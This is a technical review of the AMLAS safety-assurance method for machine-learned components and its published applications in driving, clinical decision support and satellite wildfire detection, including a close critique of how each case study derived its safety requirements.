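# Published applications of AMLAS to healthcare, automotive and aerospace systems

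## What AMLAS asks a developer to produce

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for showing that a machine-learned component is safe enough for its role in a larger system. The component might be a neural network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, or a model that suggests drug doses to an intensive-care doctor. AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside model development. Each stage produces documents, data or test results that go into a written safety argument.

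Safety methods for ordinary software start from a detailed specification against which someone can check the code. A machine-learned component has no such specification. Its developers supply examples, and training produces a function that fits them, without anyone writing down, for example, what a stop sign looks like in the rain. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend such a component to do and the explicit, testable requirements. In their view, vague requirements do the most damage with rare events, such as accidents.

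*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides machine learning into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. The York researchers kept these four stages in AMLAS and added two before them. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) presented the method in New York in February 2020 and published it a year later, according to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021).

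### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

The end product is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For example, a pedestrian detector with good evidence only from daylight has a safety case for driving in daylight but not at night.

AMLAS arguments are diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how smaller claims together support a larger one. A solution refers to a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Context fixes the terms and conditions under which a claim holds, an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unproved, and a justification gives the reason for a claim or strategy. Two kinds of arrow join these elements. "Supported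 by" arrows run from a claim down to the claims and evidence that support it, and "in context of" arrows run sideways to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may never form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains a revised AMLAS with a small example tree about a detector that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car. The top goal is that the detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. This goal has four pieces of context (the roads, the car, the detector and the list of requirements) and one assumption, that the car's safety engineers identified the right requirements. Below the goal, a strategy splits the argument into two branches, one for how the team developed the detector and one for how the team installed it. The development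 branch narrows from the claim that the model meets its requirements, to the claim that it meets one particular requirement, to the claim that it meets that requirement on images its developers never saw. The solution supporting the last claim is the file of test results.

In this notation, an assumption attached to a claim applies to everything beneath that claim. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, the omission affects every branch of the tree, however good the test results at the bottom. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that the notation only documents an argument and that readers have to judge for themselves whether the support is adequate. The diagram lets them point to the specific box they disagree with.

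For each stage, York supplies an argument pattern, a ready-made tree with blanks in curly brackets for the details of a system. The last activity of every stage is to fill in its pattern.

### The six stages

The 2021 guidance contains 17 activities and 34 artefacts, labelled [A] to [HH]. The project has to write, collect or build 24 of the artefacts. Of the other ten, six are York's blank argument patterns and four are inputs the project should already have before stage 1: the system safety requirements and descriptions of the environment, the system and the component. The table omits the six patterns and the six completed arguments, which are among the 24.

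| Stage | Goes in | Comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of environment, system and ML component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. ML safety requirements | Safety requirements for the component | ML safety requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data management | ML safety requirements | Data requirements and a report justifying them; three data sets; data generation log; data validation results |
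| 4. Model learning | ML safety requirements; development data; internal test data | The model; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | ML safety requirements; the model; verification data | Verification results; verification log |
| 6. Model deployment (2021) | System safety requirements; descriptions of environment and system; the model; operational scenarios | Erroneous behaviour log; integration test results |

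In scoping, the team starts from the hazards that the system's safety engineers found and works out what the component must do about them, allowing for anything else that could catch a mistake, such as a second sensor or a human supervisor. These requirements do not yet mention machine learning. A stop sign detector could cause a crash by missing a sign, so that the car drives into a junction at speed, or by reporting a false one, so that the car brakes and gets hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements from the number of misses tolerable in 1,000 miles, the number of video frames the car gets of each sign and the distance it needs to stop. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a sign that is not there with a probability below 1% per frame, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

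Stage 2 turns these into targets for the model. Hawkins and colleagues require two kinds, performance and robustness. For performance, Paterson and colleagues set a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a single score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes. For robustness, the model must reach the same score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. Domain experts then review the targets, or the team simulates a system that only just meets them and checks whether it stays safe.

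Using a single score is a little awkward here because a model could miss more signs, raise fewer false alarms and still reach 0.90. The 2021 guidance had warned against relying on one measure. Paterson and colleagues do ask for a separate demonstration that a model reaching the threshold meets all three of the original requirements, and the case for a single score depends largely on that demonstration.

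### Four qualities and three data sets

Data management produces more artefacts than any other stage because the data take the place of the missing specification. The team writes data requirements under four headings from the survey by Ashmore and colleagues.

Relevant data match the place where the system will be used. In the stop-sign example, the car will drive on British roads but the images come from Germany, so someone has to find and remove the signs that Britain does not use.

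Data are complete when they cover the conditions named in the robustness requirements. Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. The six features in the stop-sign example produce 1,728 combinations, not counting different types of sign. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the data for most practical systems will be incomplete, and ask the team to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. In the example, too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

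Balanced data contain enough samples of each class, or of each group that matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. Data can be balanced but incomplete, as when a collection has a thousand photographs of every road sign, all taken on sunny days.

Data are accurate when they are labelled correctly. The guidance cites an experiment on retinal images in which three specialists first settled the labels by voting and later by adjudicating their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors after the change.

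The team then generates three separate data sets. Developers train and tune models on the development data and use the internal test data to judge finished candidates. They don't see the verification data until they consider a model fit for release, because a developer who knows which images cause failures can find a model that passes on those images but still fails on similar ones. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who gather verification data to look for realistic ways to break the model, including rare combinations such as fog, rain and ice together with a vehicle on the wrong side of the road.

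The two versions of AMLAS differ on whether all four qualities apply to this hidden set. In the 2021 guidance, developers check all three sets against the data requirements. Paterson and colleagues exempt the verification data from balance and completeness because, they argue, a good verification set should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases.

### From training to deployment

In stage 4, the developers train several candidate models and record each significant choice, and the reason for it, in the development log. If more than one model passes the internal tests, the developers must choose between them, for instance by weighing missed signs against false alarms, and record that reasoning too.

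Verification is independent of development. Every ML safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, which can be a test on the hidden data or a mathematical proof. A proof might establish that no change smaller than a certain size will alter the model's output for an image. Such results are rigorous but narrow. For example, a bound on changes in pixel values is little evidence of how the model handles rain until someone works out how rain changes those values. Paterson and colleagues also concede that proof techniques do not yet scale to many networks used in industry.

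Deployment connects the model to real sensors and to the rest of the system. In the 2021 version, the team predicts what errors the model will make, records them in an erroneous behaviour log and designs the system to tolerate them. For instance, a pedestrian detector that errs on single frames may be acceptable if the car acts on the majority result from several consecutive frames. This helps only when the errors are scattered, and fog that hides a pedestrian in one frame will probably hide them in the next. The team then tests the whole system on operational scenarios, such as changing lanes on a motorway, in simulation, on the real hardware or both.

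Developers can return from any stage to an earlier one. If no candidate model passes the internal tests, they must go back to the data or the requirements. If they discover a new way the model can fail, they may have to return to the hazard analysis of the whole system.

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues trained a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal in 60.2% of missions, spent an average of 15.94 timesteps in unsafe zones and collided in 7.56% of missions. It also passed 500 random verification trials. The verification plan then called for 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. In these, the vehicle reached its goal in only 57.6%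 of missions, and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 timesteps. Both results missed the requirements, so Imrie and colleagues advise a return to stage 3.

The loop worked as intended, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With these numbers of trials, 60.2% and 57.6% are both within sampling error of the 60% threshold. The 20-timestep limit applied to each mission, but the tests compared it with an average, so they don't show how many missions exceeded it. AMLAS calls for a justification that the tests are sufficient but sets no minimum number of trials.

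### What AMLAS leaves out

AMLAS covers one machine-learned component and takes the system's safety requirements as given, so Hawkins and colleagues tell readers to use it with standards for the whole system. It mainly targets offline supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples and stays fixed once in use. Paterson and colleagues add that they mean traditional models, such as image classifiers, not large language models.

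Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, fits AMLAS less well. The 2021 guidance suggested that AMLAS might still help, particularly its stages on requirements and data. Imrie and colleagues, including Hawkins, later concluded that it does not directly apply. An agent generates its own data by acting, so there is no fixed collection to divide into three data sets. They replace these with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. One of the main case studies, a system that advises on sepsis treatment, used reinforcement learning before this adaptation existed.

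*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which comes from outside York, criticises AMLAS for concentrating on the period before release, with too little on systems that keep learning in use, and for having few tools to automate the paperwork. Paterson and colleagues largely agree with the first criticism and list continuous assurance as future work. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* partly addresses the second by offering a prototype add-on, dated May 2022, for the drawing program Microsoft Visio. The add-on assembles the safety case as the user adds artefacts, but it does not produce the evidence.

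### The 2021 and 2025 versions

The first five stages are much the same in both versions. Paterson and colleagues rewrote the sixth, which brings the totals to 18 activities and 36 artefacts. They replaced the erroneous behaviour log and the operational scenarios with a log of deployment assumptions (about hardware, sensors, software libraries and the inputs the model is likely to receive), a specification of the platform, a report on whether the platform matches the assumptions, and a plan for integration tests. In the stop-sign example, the developers train the model with one software library, but the car's computer needs a lighter one that stores the model's weights at lower precision. The deployed model therefore differs slightly from the one that passed verification, and the team has to repeat the verification on the car's hardware.

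The 2021 guidance already required the system to monitor the model's outputs and internal states and to check key assumptions during operation, but it left the claim about continued safe behaviour in use mostly undeveloped and referred readers elsewhere. The 2025 version separates two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring compares the component with its requirements while it runs, and switches to a fallback if the component doesn't meet them. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves still suit the setting. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis whose clinical use revealed hazards that the designers had not foreseen, so the team returned to the original hazard analysis.

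The 2025 version also narrows Stage 6, which used to test the whole system against its safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues place system-level testing outside AMLAS, so the stage now has to show only that installation has not made the model worse and that someone will notice if the assumptions stop holding. A team that followed this version alone could finish with better evidence about its platform but less about how the car behaves.

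Most published case studies predate the change. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, for example, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built their safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake from the 34 artefacts of the 2021 version.

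## The systems studied and how much of AMLAS each one used

Two published case studies apply all six stages of AMLAS, as York published them, to a component that was actually built. One covers SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian emergency brake, and the other covers a satellite system that raises wildfire alerts. Other studies use some of the stages, adapt them, or reach a safety case by a different route. York counts some of these studies as AMLAS applications too, so the label alone doesn't reliably show what a team did.

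### Sepsis and prostate cancer

The AI Clinician recommends drug doses for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they have no agreed standard for the doses. Researchers at Imperial College London built the system with reinforcement learning. At each point in a patient's treatment, it picks one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose, and a doctor decides whether to follow the advice. The system learned from records of what doctors had given, not by experimenting on patients. It received a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and a penalty if not.

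Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied what they call the principles of AMLAS to the existing AI Clinician model. They used 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They defined four hazardous situations, each involving too much or too little treatment, and counted how often doctors and the model made the unsafe choice. They then retrained the model with an extra penalty for those choices, which produced a second, modified AI Clinician. They describe the original as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stands.

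They also say that the project did not address data management or field testing, which rules out stages 3 and 6. Stage 5 is harder to score. They tested both versions against the four situations, but their overall counts of unsafe recommendations come from the training data, not from a hidden verification set.

The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a further experiment in which 40 doctors of varying seniority received the system's advice in a simulated intensive-care unit. The team wanted to know what makes doctors trust or question a recommendation. The experiment tests the doctors more than the model, but their judgement matters because a doctor is the system's last safeguard.

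The same page lists an earlier study involving York researchers, *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (March 2021), on vasopressor dosing. Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli co-wrote it and later worked on the AI Clinician paper. The table below leaves out the earlier study because York's published lists of AMLAS applications do not include it.

The prostate cancer system, the Paige Prostate Suite, is a commercial product that analyses scanned slides of prostate biopsies. Its first model labels each slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the spot most likely to contain cancer and fogs out the tissue it classifies as harmless. A second model then measures the tumour and grades the cancer on the Gleason scale, which describes how far the glands have lost their normal pattern. The second model receives only slides that the first one flagged, so it cannot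 detect a cancer that the first one missed. A third model looks for cancer growing around nerves, but the safety analysis concentrates on the other two. Pathologists have to click a button to see the models' results, and they make the diagnosis themselves.

Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, studied the suite during a trial at three National Health Service (NHS) trusts. All three used the same algorithm but connected it differently. One hospital linked the suite directly to its laboratory records, another connected it through its specimen-tracking system, and the third uploaded each day's images to the cloud. At the site that Jia and colleagues analysed, staff did not want the suite to have patients' identities, so the hospital removed them before sending slides and used a link to match the results to patients afterwards.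 This process could assign results to the wrong patient, a risk that testing the model alone would not reveal.

Paterson and colleagues call the study by Jia and colleagues an application of AMLAS, but Jia and colleagues mention AMLAS only under related work, as a method for the development phase. They use their own four-step method, which maps the clinical workflow, identifies hazards, analyses risks and then sets out a safety case. Their argument is in Goal Structuring Notation, but its lowest claims have no evidence attached. They leave that evidence to the wider evaluation and to local clinical safety teams.

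York's description has some merit, because the team returned to its hazard analysis, which bears on stage 1. But the published safety case has no data requirements, training log or verification set, so it is probably better to treat it as a companion to AMLAS. The trial has since reported, and according to the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), it provided new evidence that hospitals can use such a system safely in routine diagnosis. Clare Verrill led the study and co-wrote the safety case.

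### Pedestrians and road signs

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) is the oldest of the automotive studies and predates the AMLAS guidance. The study, from Bosch and the University of York, considers a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing on a British road in daylight. A stereo camera above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second, and a neural network proposes regions of each image that might contain a person and classifies them. The car is hypothetical, but the team trained a real network on JAAD, a public data set.

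Gauerhof and colleagues followed an earlier York process with five stages: requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. They concentrated on the first three. AMLAS later added a separate scoping stage at the start, and its argument patterns developed from those of the earlier process.

RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, Lund University and four companies developed SMIRK in a two-year project. It is a driver-assistance function that can only brake, and it runs in the commercial simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC on a virtual Audi A4 with a radar and one forward-facing camera. Borg and colleagues warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

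Its components work in sequence:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that car and object keep moving as they are.
2. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a pedestrian detector. This is a version of YOLOv5, a widely used neural network that locates and labels objects in a single pass.
3. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data.
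4. A set of hand-written rules applies a sanity check, for instance that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, SMIRK brakes at full power.

Steps 3 and 4 can only cancel a braking decision. They protect against braking for a traffic cone, but they can't help if the radar or YOLOv5 misses a pedestrian, and an overly sensitive anomaly detector could stop the car from braking for a real person. Borg and colleagues include everything except the radar calculation and the final brake command in the "pedestrian recognition component". Their safety case therefore covers two trained models and some ordinary code, whereas a simpler application of AMLAS would cover one model.

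SMIRK's operating domain was kept very small so that the work could be finished. SMIRK drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case was still large, and it was published with the code and about 185 GB of image data.

Paterson and colleagues explain the revised AMLAS using a hypothetical road-sign detector for a car. One stage of the detector draws boxes around objects in the camera image and another labels them. The results go into a database of nearby objects, together with information from other sensors, and a decision component uses the database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering. Nobody built the car, and Paterson and colleagues only suppose what computer and software a team might use. The example shows what each AMLAS stage requires, but it cannot show that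 a real project met those requirements.

### Wildfire alerts from orbit

The aerospace system is a design for eight CubeSats, small satellites built to a standard format, that would detect wildfires from an altitude of 450 km. Each would orbit the Earth about every 94 minutes, and the eight would be spaced to pass over any given place at regular intervals. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), from York and the Glasgow space company Craft Prospect, developed the system's safety case in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*.

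The main reason to put machine learning on the satellite is limited bandwidth. A full image takes up 20.4 MB and a text alert 5 kB. During an eight-minute pass over the ground station, a satellite could send about 30 images, which someone on the ground would then have to search for fires. It could send 30 alerts in 0.12 seconds. Speed matters because, by the team's estimate, NASA's existing fire service can take up to about 51 hours to report a fire after it becomes visible.

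A neural network called a U-Net runs on the satellite and classifies each pixel as active fire or not. The satellite then sends the fire's location and detection time to the ground ahead of all other data, and the fire service decides how to respond. The satellite can send images later for checking and for commercial uses such as mapping burnt land, which the safety case does not cover. This safety case is for Oregon, although the developers want the model to work worldwide.

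Hawkins and colleagues worked through all six AMLAS stages, but stage 6 was limited because the component has not flown. For that stage, they ran it in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which real equipment receives simulated inputs, and fed it real Landsat-8 satellite images of Oregon.

### Newer work from 2025 and 2026

Imrie and colleagues (2025) applied the AMLAS stages to a simulated delivery vehicle. A reinforcement learning agent sets the speed of each of the vehicle's two wheels separately. The agent relies on 48 range sensors, 16 each for the destination, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. All three change position at random between missions, and the vehicle has to reach the destination before its energy runs out.

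Stage 1 is the same as in ordinary AMLAS. Stage 2 is almost unnecessary in this example, because the agent controls the whole vehicle and the vehicle's requirements can serve directly as the agent's. Stage 3 changes the most. The method's developers wrote the study around a small invented problem, so it mainly shows that the adapted stages fit together. It is still unknown how well they would work for a real robot.

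*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites AMLAS without applying it. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues wrote a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions and commentary. They are concerned about passengers telling the car to do something dangerous, such as reversing towards a pedestrian. They argue that existing safety cases for self-driving systems do not deal with hazards of this kind.

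The RAISE method starts from a finished system. The analyst works out which instructions would be dangerous in each of nine situations, such as overtaking or making a U-turn. The analyst then fills in argument patterns about rejecting bad instructions and accepting good ones, and finally looks for evidence in the system's documents. RAISE has no steps for data requirements, training or a hidden verification set, so it covers little of what AMLAS does in its middle stages.

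Yu and colleagues also mention safety work on trajectory prediction in Baidu's Apollo driving software and on small autonomous vehicles made by Quanser. They list AMLAS among several methods that researchers have used on such systems but do not say which method was used on which system, so their paper alone does not show that AMLAS was applied to either. Industrial use may go further than the literature, as Murray Ireland of Craft Prospect says on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page that the company is now using AMLAS on other autonomous space technologies.

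### Coverage of the six stages

| System | Domain | Year | Stages applied | Setting | York authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing study | Automotive | 2020 | Requirements, data and model learning, in a five-stage forerunner of AMLAS | Public road images; hypothetical car | Yes, with Bosch |
| AI Clinician | Healthcare | 2022 | 1, 2 and 4; part of 5 | Past patient records | Yes, with Imperial |
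| SMIRK | Automotive | 2022 | All six | Simulator | No |
| CubeSat wildfire alerts | Aerospace | 2023 | All six; 6 in simulation only | Real satellite images; simulated mission | Yes, with Craft Prospect |
| Paige Prostate Suite | Healthcare | 2025 | None by name; its own method for deployment hazards | Real use in NHS hospitals | Yes, with Oxford and Paige |
| Road-sign detector | Automotive | 2025 | All six, as an illustration | No system built | Yes |
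| Delivery vehicle | Mobile robotics | 2025 | All six, adapted to reinforcement learning | Simulation | Yes |

The one system that hospitals use on real patients uses the least of AMLAS in its published safety case, while the systems that used all six stages are simulations, a worked example and a satellite component that has not flown. One likely reason is that a research team can choose a problem small enough to document completely, while a hospital buys a finished product and has to rely on the vendor for evidence about how it was trained.

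### Which safety case came first

Hawkins and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the wildfire work is the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learned component with explicit argument and evidence. Borg and colleagues claim more narrowly that SMIRK is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers.

The wildfire paper's claim is hard to accept as it stands, because SMIRK, which Borg and colleagues published in 2022, also has an explicit argument and explicit evidence. The journal received the wildfire paper in September 2022 and published it in July 2023. The paper does not cite SMIRK.

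On the published record, SMIRK's safety case has a better claim than the wildfire system's to be the first complete one. SMIRK is a demonstration meant to run only in a simulator, so its final tests took place in the setting that its safety claim covers. The wildfire component processes real satellite images and is meant for orbit, but its tests used a stand-in for a spacecraft, and Hawkins and colleagues say that they still intend to develop the deployment part of the argument. Their safety case can claim to be an early one for a component intended for real use.

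Festor and colleagues claim the first successful attempt to define and test safety requirements, across several hazards, for a reinforcement learning system that gives clinical advice. This doesn't conflict with the other two claims, since Festor and colleagues never claimed a complete safety case.

SMIRK's independence also has limits. None of its authors worked at York, and Paterson and colleagues welcome it as impartial evidence about AMLAS. But Borg and colleagues took most of their requirements from the 2020 pedestrian crossing study, four of whose authors also helped write the AMLAS guidance, and they took an accuracy target from an example in the guidance itself. This was reasonable because it let them compare their results with earlier work. SMIRK is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders can follow the six stages than that they can work out suitable requirements without York's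 help.

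## From hazards to measurable requirements

Teams applying AMLAS set numerical safety targets in its first two stages, scoping and ML safety requirements. Ideally, each target would be based on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, but most targets in the published cases are based on the performance of an existing service or on an earlier paper. SMIRK's developers, for example, took most of theirs from the University of York.

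### Wildfire alerts

Hawkins and colleagues identify two hazards for the wildfire system. Emergency services could miss a real fire, or an alert could send them to a fire that does not exist. A fire that crews reach late has had longer to grow, and a false alert can tie up crews that a real fire needs. The team set four system safety requirements, the first three for missed fires and the last for false alerts:

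1. The service must locate an active fire within 200 m of its true position.
2. It must inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting.
3. It must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest.
4. It must not raise false alerts more often than an existing service, which averages 52 a month.

The existing service is NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS). The paper leaves out the safety assessment that produced this list, so readers can't tell whether the team overlooked a hazard or why the location limit is 200 m.

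Meeting the first, third and fourth requirements depends on both the ML component and the rest of the system. The team did not assign the three-hour rule to the ML component, because the delay depends mainly on how often a satellite passes over and how long the alert takes to reach the emergency services, and a better neural network would not change either.

This is mostly right, but the component has some effect on the delay, because if the model misses a fire on one pass, the next chance to detect it comes with the next satellite. The team also excluded night-time images and fires smaller than 30 by 30 m from the model's scope. A fire that starts at dusk or grows slowly could therefore burn for more than three hours before the model is required to detect it. Some other part of the system would have to detect such fires in the meantime, and the paper covers only the ML component's safety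 case.

### The wildfire numbers worked through

The wildfire paper is the most useful of the case studies on stage 2 because it gives a reason for every ML safety requirement.

| System safety requirement | ML safety requirement | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Locate fires within 200 m | Every point the model marks as fire is less than 6 pixels outside the real fire's boundary | 6 pixels represent 180 m |
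| Identify 95% of fires | Identify 95% of real fires that meet the Schroeder conditions | FIRMS misses 5% |
| No more false alerts than FIRMS | Report fire in a frame without one no more than 52 times a month | Average false alerts from FIRMS in the United States |
| All three | Meet the targets above across listed types of land, fire, cloud, time of day and season | Fire detection varies with these factors |

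The location target leaves 20 m for all other sources of error, including the satellite's estimate of where its camera is pointing. From an altitude of 450 km, 20 m on the ground corresponds to an angle of about 0.0025 degrees, so the satellite would need either very precise pointing or a way to correct its positions against landmarks.

Six pixels equal 180 m only if each pixel is 30 m wide, as in the Landsat-8 images that the team used for training. But the paper lists a maximum resolution of 10 m per pixel for the CubeSat's imager, which would make six pixels 60 m. The location target would then be stricter than necessary, which does no harm. However, each fire would also cover nine times as many pixels as in training, which might worsen the model's performance.

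Pixel size also affects coverage. The component processes one frame every five seconds, during which the satellite moves 35.7 km over the ground, at 7.14 km a second. According to the paper, an image covers 32.5 by 19.6 km, so some ground between frames would not be imaged. With 30 m pixels, the stated frame of 2,100 by 1,575 pixels would cover about 63 by 47 km, and there would be no gaps. The discrepancy matters because the 95% requirement applies only to fires that the instrument captures, so fires in a gap would not count as misses.

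The team set the detection target to match the 5% miss rate of FIRMS. The system has to find 95% of all the active fires it captures. The model has the same 95% target, but only for fires intense enough to meet the Schroeder conditions, an accepted threshold for labelling active fires in satellite data.

The model is also allowed to miss as many fires as the whole system, which leaves no allowance for misses elsewhere. Suppose the model finds exactly 95% of fires and the radio link delivers 99% of the alerts. The emergency services would then hear about roughly 94% of fires, which is below the system requirement. Later passes might make up the difference, but the derivation doesn't include them.

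According to Hawkins and colleagues, false alerts are dangerous because they can draw crews away from places that need them and can annoy operators until they ignore real alerts or turn the system off. The team again used FIRMS as the standard. In an average month, FIRMS makes around 5,000 wildfire detections in the United States, of which about 52 (roughly 1%) are false.

This safety case is for Oregon, but the team uses the national figure as a guide to the performance Oregon needs. That lets a system for one state raise as many false alerts as FIRMS does for the whole country. A limit of about 1% of detections would have been a closer match. A monthly total also depends on how many frames the satellites process, so the team has to convert it before comparing it with results from a fixed set of test images.

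The robustness requirement covers five types of land, three fire sizes, two intensities, five levels of cloud, three times of day and four seasons, for a total of 1,800 combinations. It excludes desert, sea, night, the smallest fires and the weakest fires, which makes it easier to meet but narrows the safety claim.

Matching an existing service is a reasonable target when nobody has agreed on a tolerable level of harm. It works best if the new system adds to the old one. Emergency services do not rely on FIRMS alone, and Hawkins and colleagues expect responders to check satellite alerts against local reports where they can. If a fire service came to depend on the satellites and cut back its other sources, a 5% miss rate could be too high, even though it matches the FIRMS rate.

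### Missed pedestrians and ghost braking

Borg and colleagues held a hazard workshop with people from all the organisations behind SMIRK. They identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated each for severity and controllability (how well the driver could prevent the harm).

A pedestrian the detector misses is very likely to die, but controllability is high because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking is slightly less severe, though it can also kill, and its controllability is very low because the driver has no chance to counteract it. It is therefore also a serious hazard, so SMIRK's designers could not simply make the detector as sensitive as possible.

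SMIRK has a single system safety requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split it into two requirements. To meet the "if", the component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision calculated from radar is less than four seconds. To meet the "only if", it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement covers only part of the hazard, because a life-size advertising figure of a person could closely resemble the training data, and only the general limit on false positives would then apply.

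The six performance requirements apply to pedestrians on or close to the road:

| What the requirement covers | Target | Stated origin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% within 80 m | An example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% within 50 m | Inspired by a 2019 paper by Henriksson and others |
| False positives | At most 0.1% per image within 80 m | Inspired by the same 2019 paper |
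| Consecutive images | In 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian within 80 m missed more than once | Adapted from the pedestrian crossing study |
| Position | Within 50 cm of the true position, up to 80 m away | Adapted from the pedestrian crossing study |
| Speed | At least 10 images a second in the simulator | Going faster would barely shorten the braking distance |

Four robustness requirements also apply to pedestrians within 50 m. The component must perform as required in every situation within its operating domain, and it must identify pedestrians in any upright pose and of any size or appearance. The operating domain requirement comes from the pedestrian crossing study, and the pose requirement comes from the AMLAS guidance. The team added the size and appearance requirements after reviewers inspected the requirements document.

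None of these four has its own numerical target, so testers have to apply the performance targets to each group of pedestrians. The word "upright" also excludes people sitting or lying on the road, whom SMIRK is not designed to recognise, so the safety claim does not cover someone who has fallen in front of the car.

The pedestrian crossing study had another robustness requirement, that detection should keep working when other components fail in specified ways. SMIRK's four robustness requirements do not cover this, although its data requirements include images showing the effects of such failures.

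### Where SMIRK's numbers came from

The 93% target has the weakest basis. Borg and colleagues reused it from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked it in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. These checks show that SMIRK can reach 93%, but they provide little evidence about whether 93% is safe enough. To determine that, someone would have to decide how many missed pedestrians are tolerable and derive the detector's target from that number.

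Paterson and colleagues outline such a calculation for their stop-sign detector and suggest basing the tolerable number of misses on the performance of a careful and competent human driver. But they give no figure and don't show how the calculation leads to 95% of frames. They also list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question about AMLAS. SMIRK's developers therefore had no fully worked York example to follow.

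The four-second threshold is better supported. It comes from an earlier pedestrian detection system, and Borg and colleagues checked it against braking distances at different speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m range in most of the performance requirements.

Some of the numbers SMIRK borrowed mean something different in the new system. In the pedestrian crossing study, Gauerhof and colleagues allowed the detector to miss a pedestrian in one frame out of five. Their camera takes 30 images a second, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. SMIRK's camera takes 10 images a second, so five frames last half a second instead of a sixth of a second. At the top speeds in the two studies, the car travels about 9.7 m over five frames in SMIRK, compared with 2.8 m in the original study. SMIRK's published process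 also evaluates one image at a time, so the original reason for tolerating a missed frame doesn't apply.

The sequence requirement may also be much stricter than the 93% target, depending on how misses cluster. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 7% of images, and the misses were independent, it would miss the pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of five-image sequences. The limit is 1%, and to meet it the detector could miss the pedestrian in only about 3% of images.

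The limit on false positives is hard to relate to ghost braking. An object that the radar tracks for the last four seconds before a collision appears in about 40 images. If the component wrongly reports a pedestrian in 0.1% of images, and errors are again assumed to be independent, the chance of at least one false report during the approach is about 4%. Real errors would probably cluster, with most objects causing none and a few causing many. The requirements do not set a tolerable number of ghost-braking events, even though the workshop had concluded that the driver could do nothing about them.

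The pedestrian crossing study justifies its numbers only briefly. It accepts an error of 50 cm in a pedestrian's position based on an assessment that this leaves enough of a safety margin, but gives no further detail. It requires detection at 50 m because a car travelling at 60 km/h needs that distance to stop comfortably.

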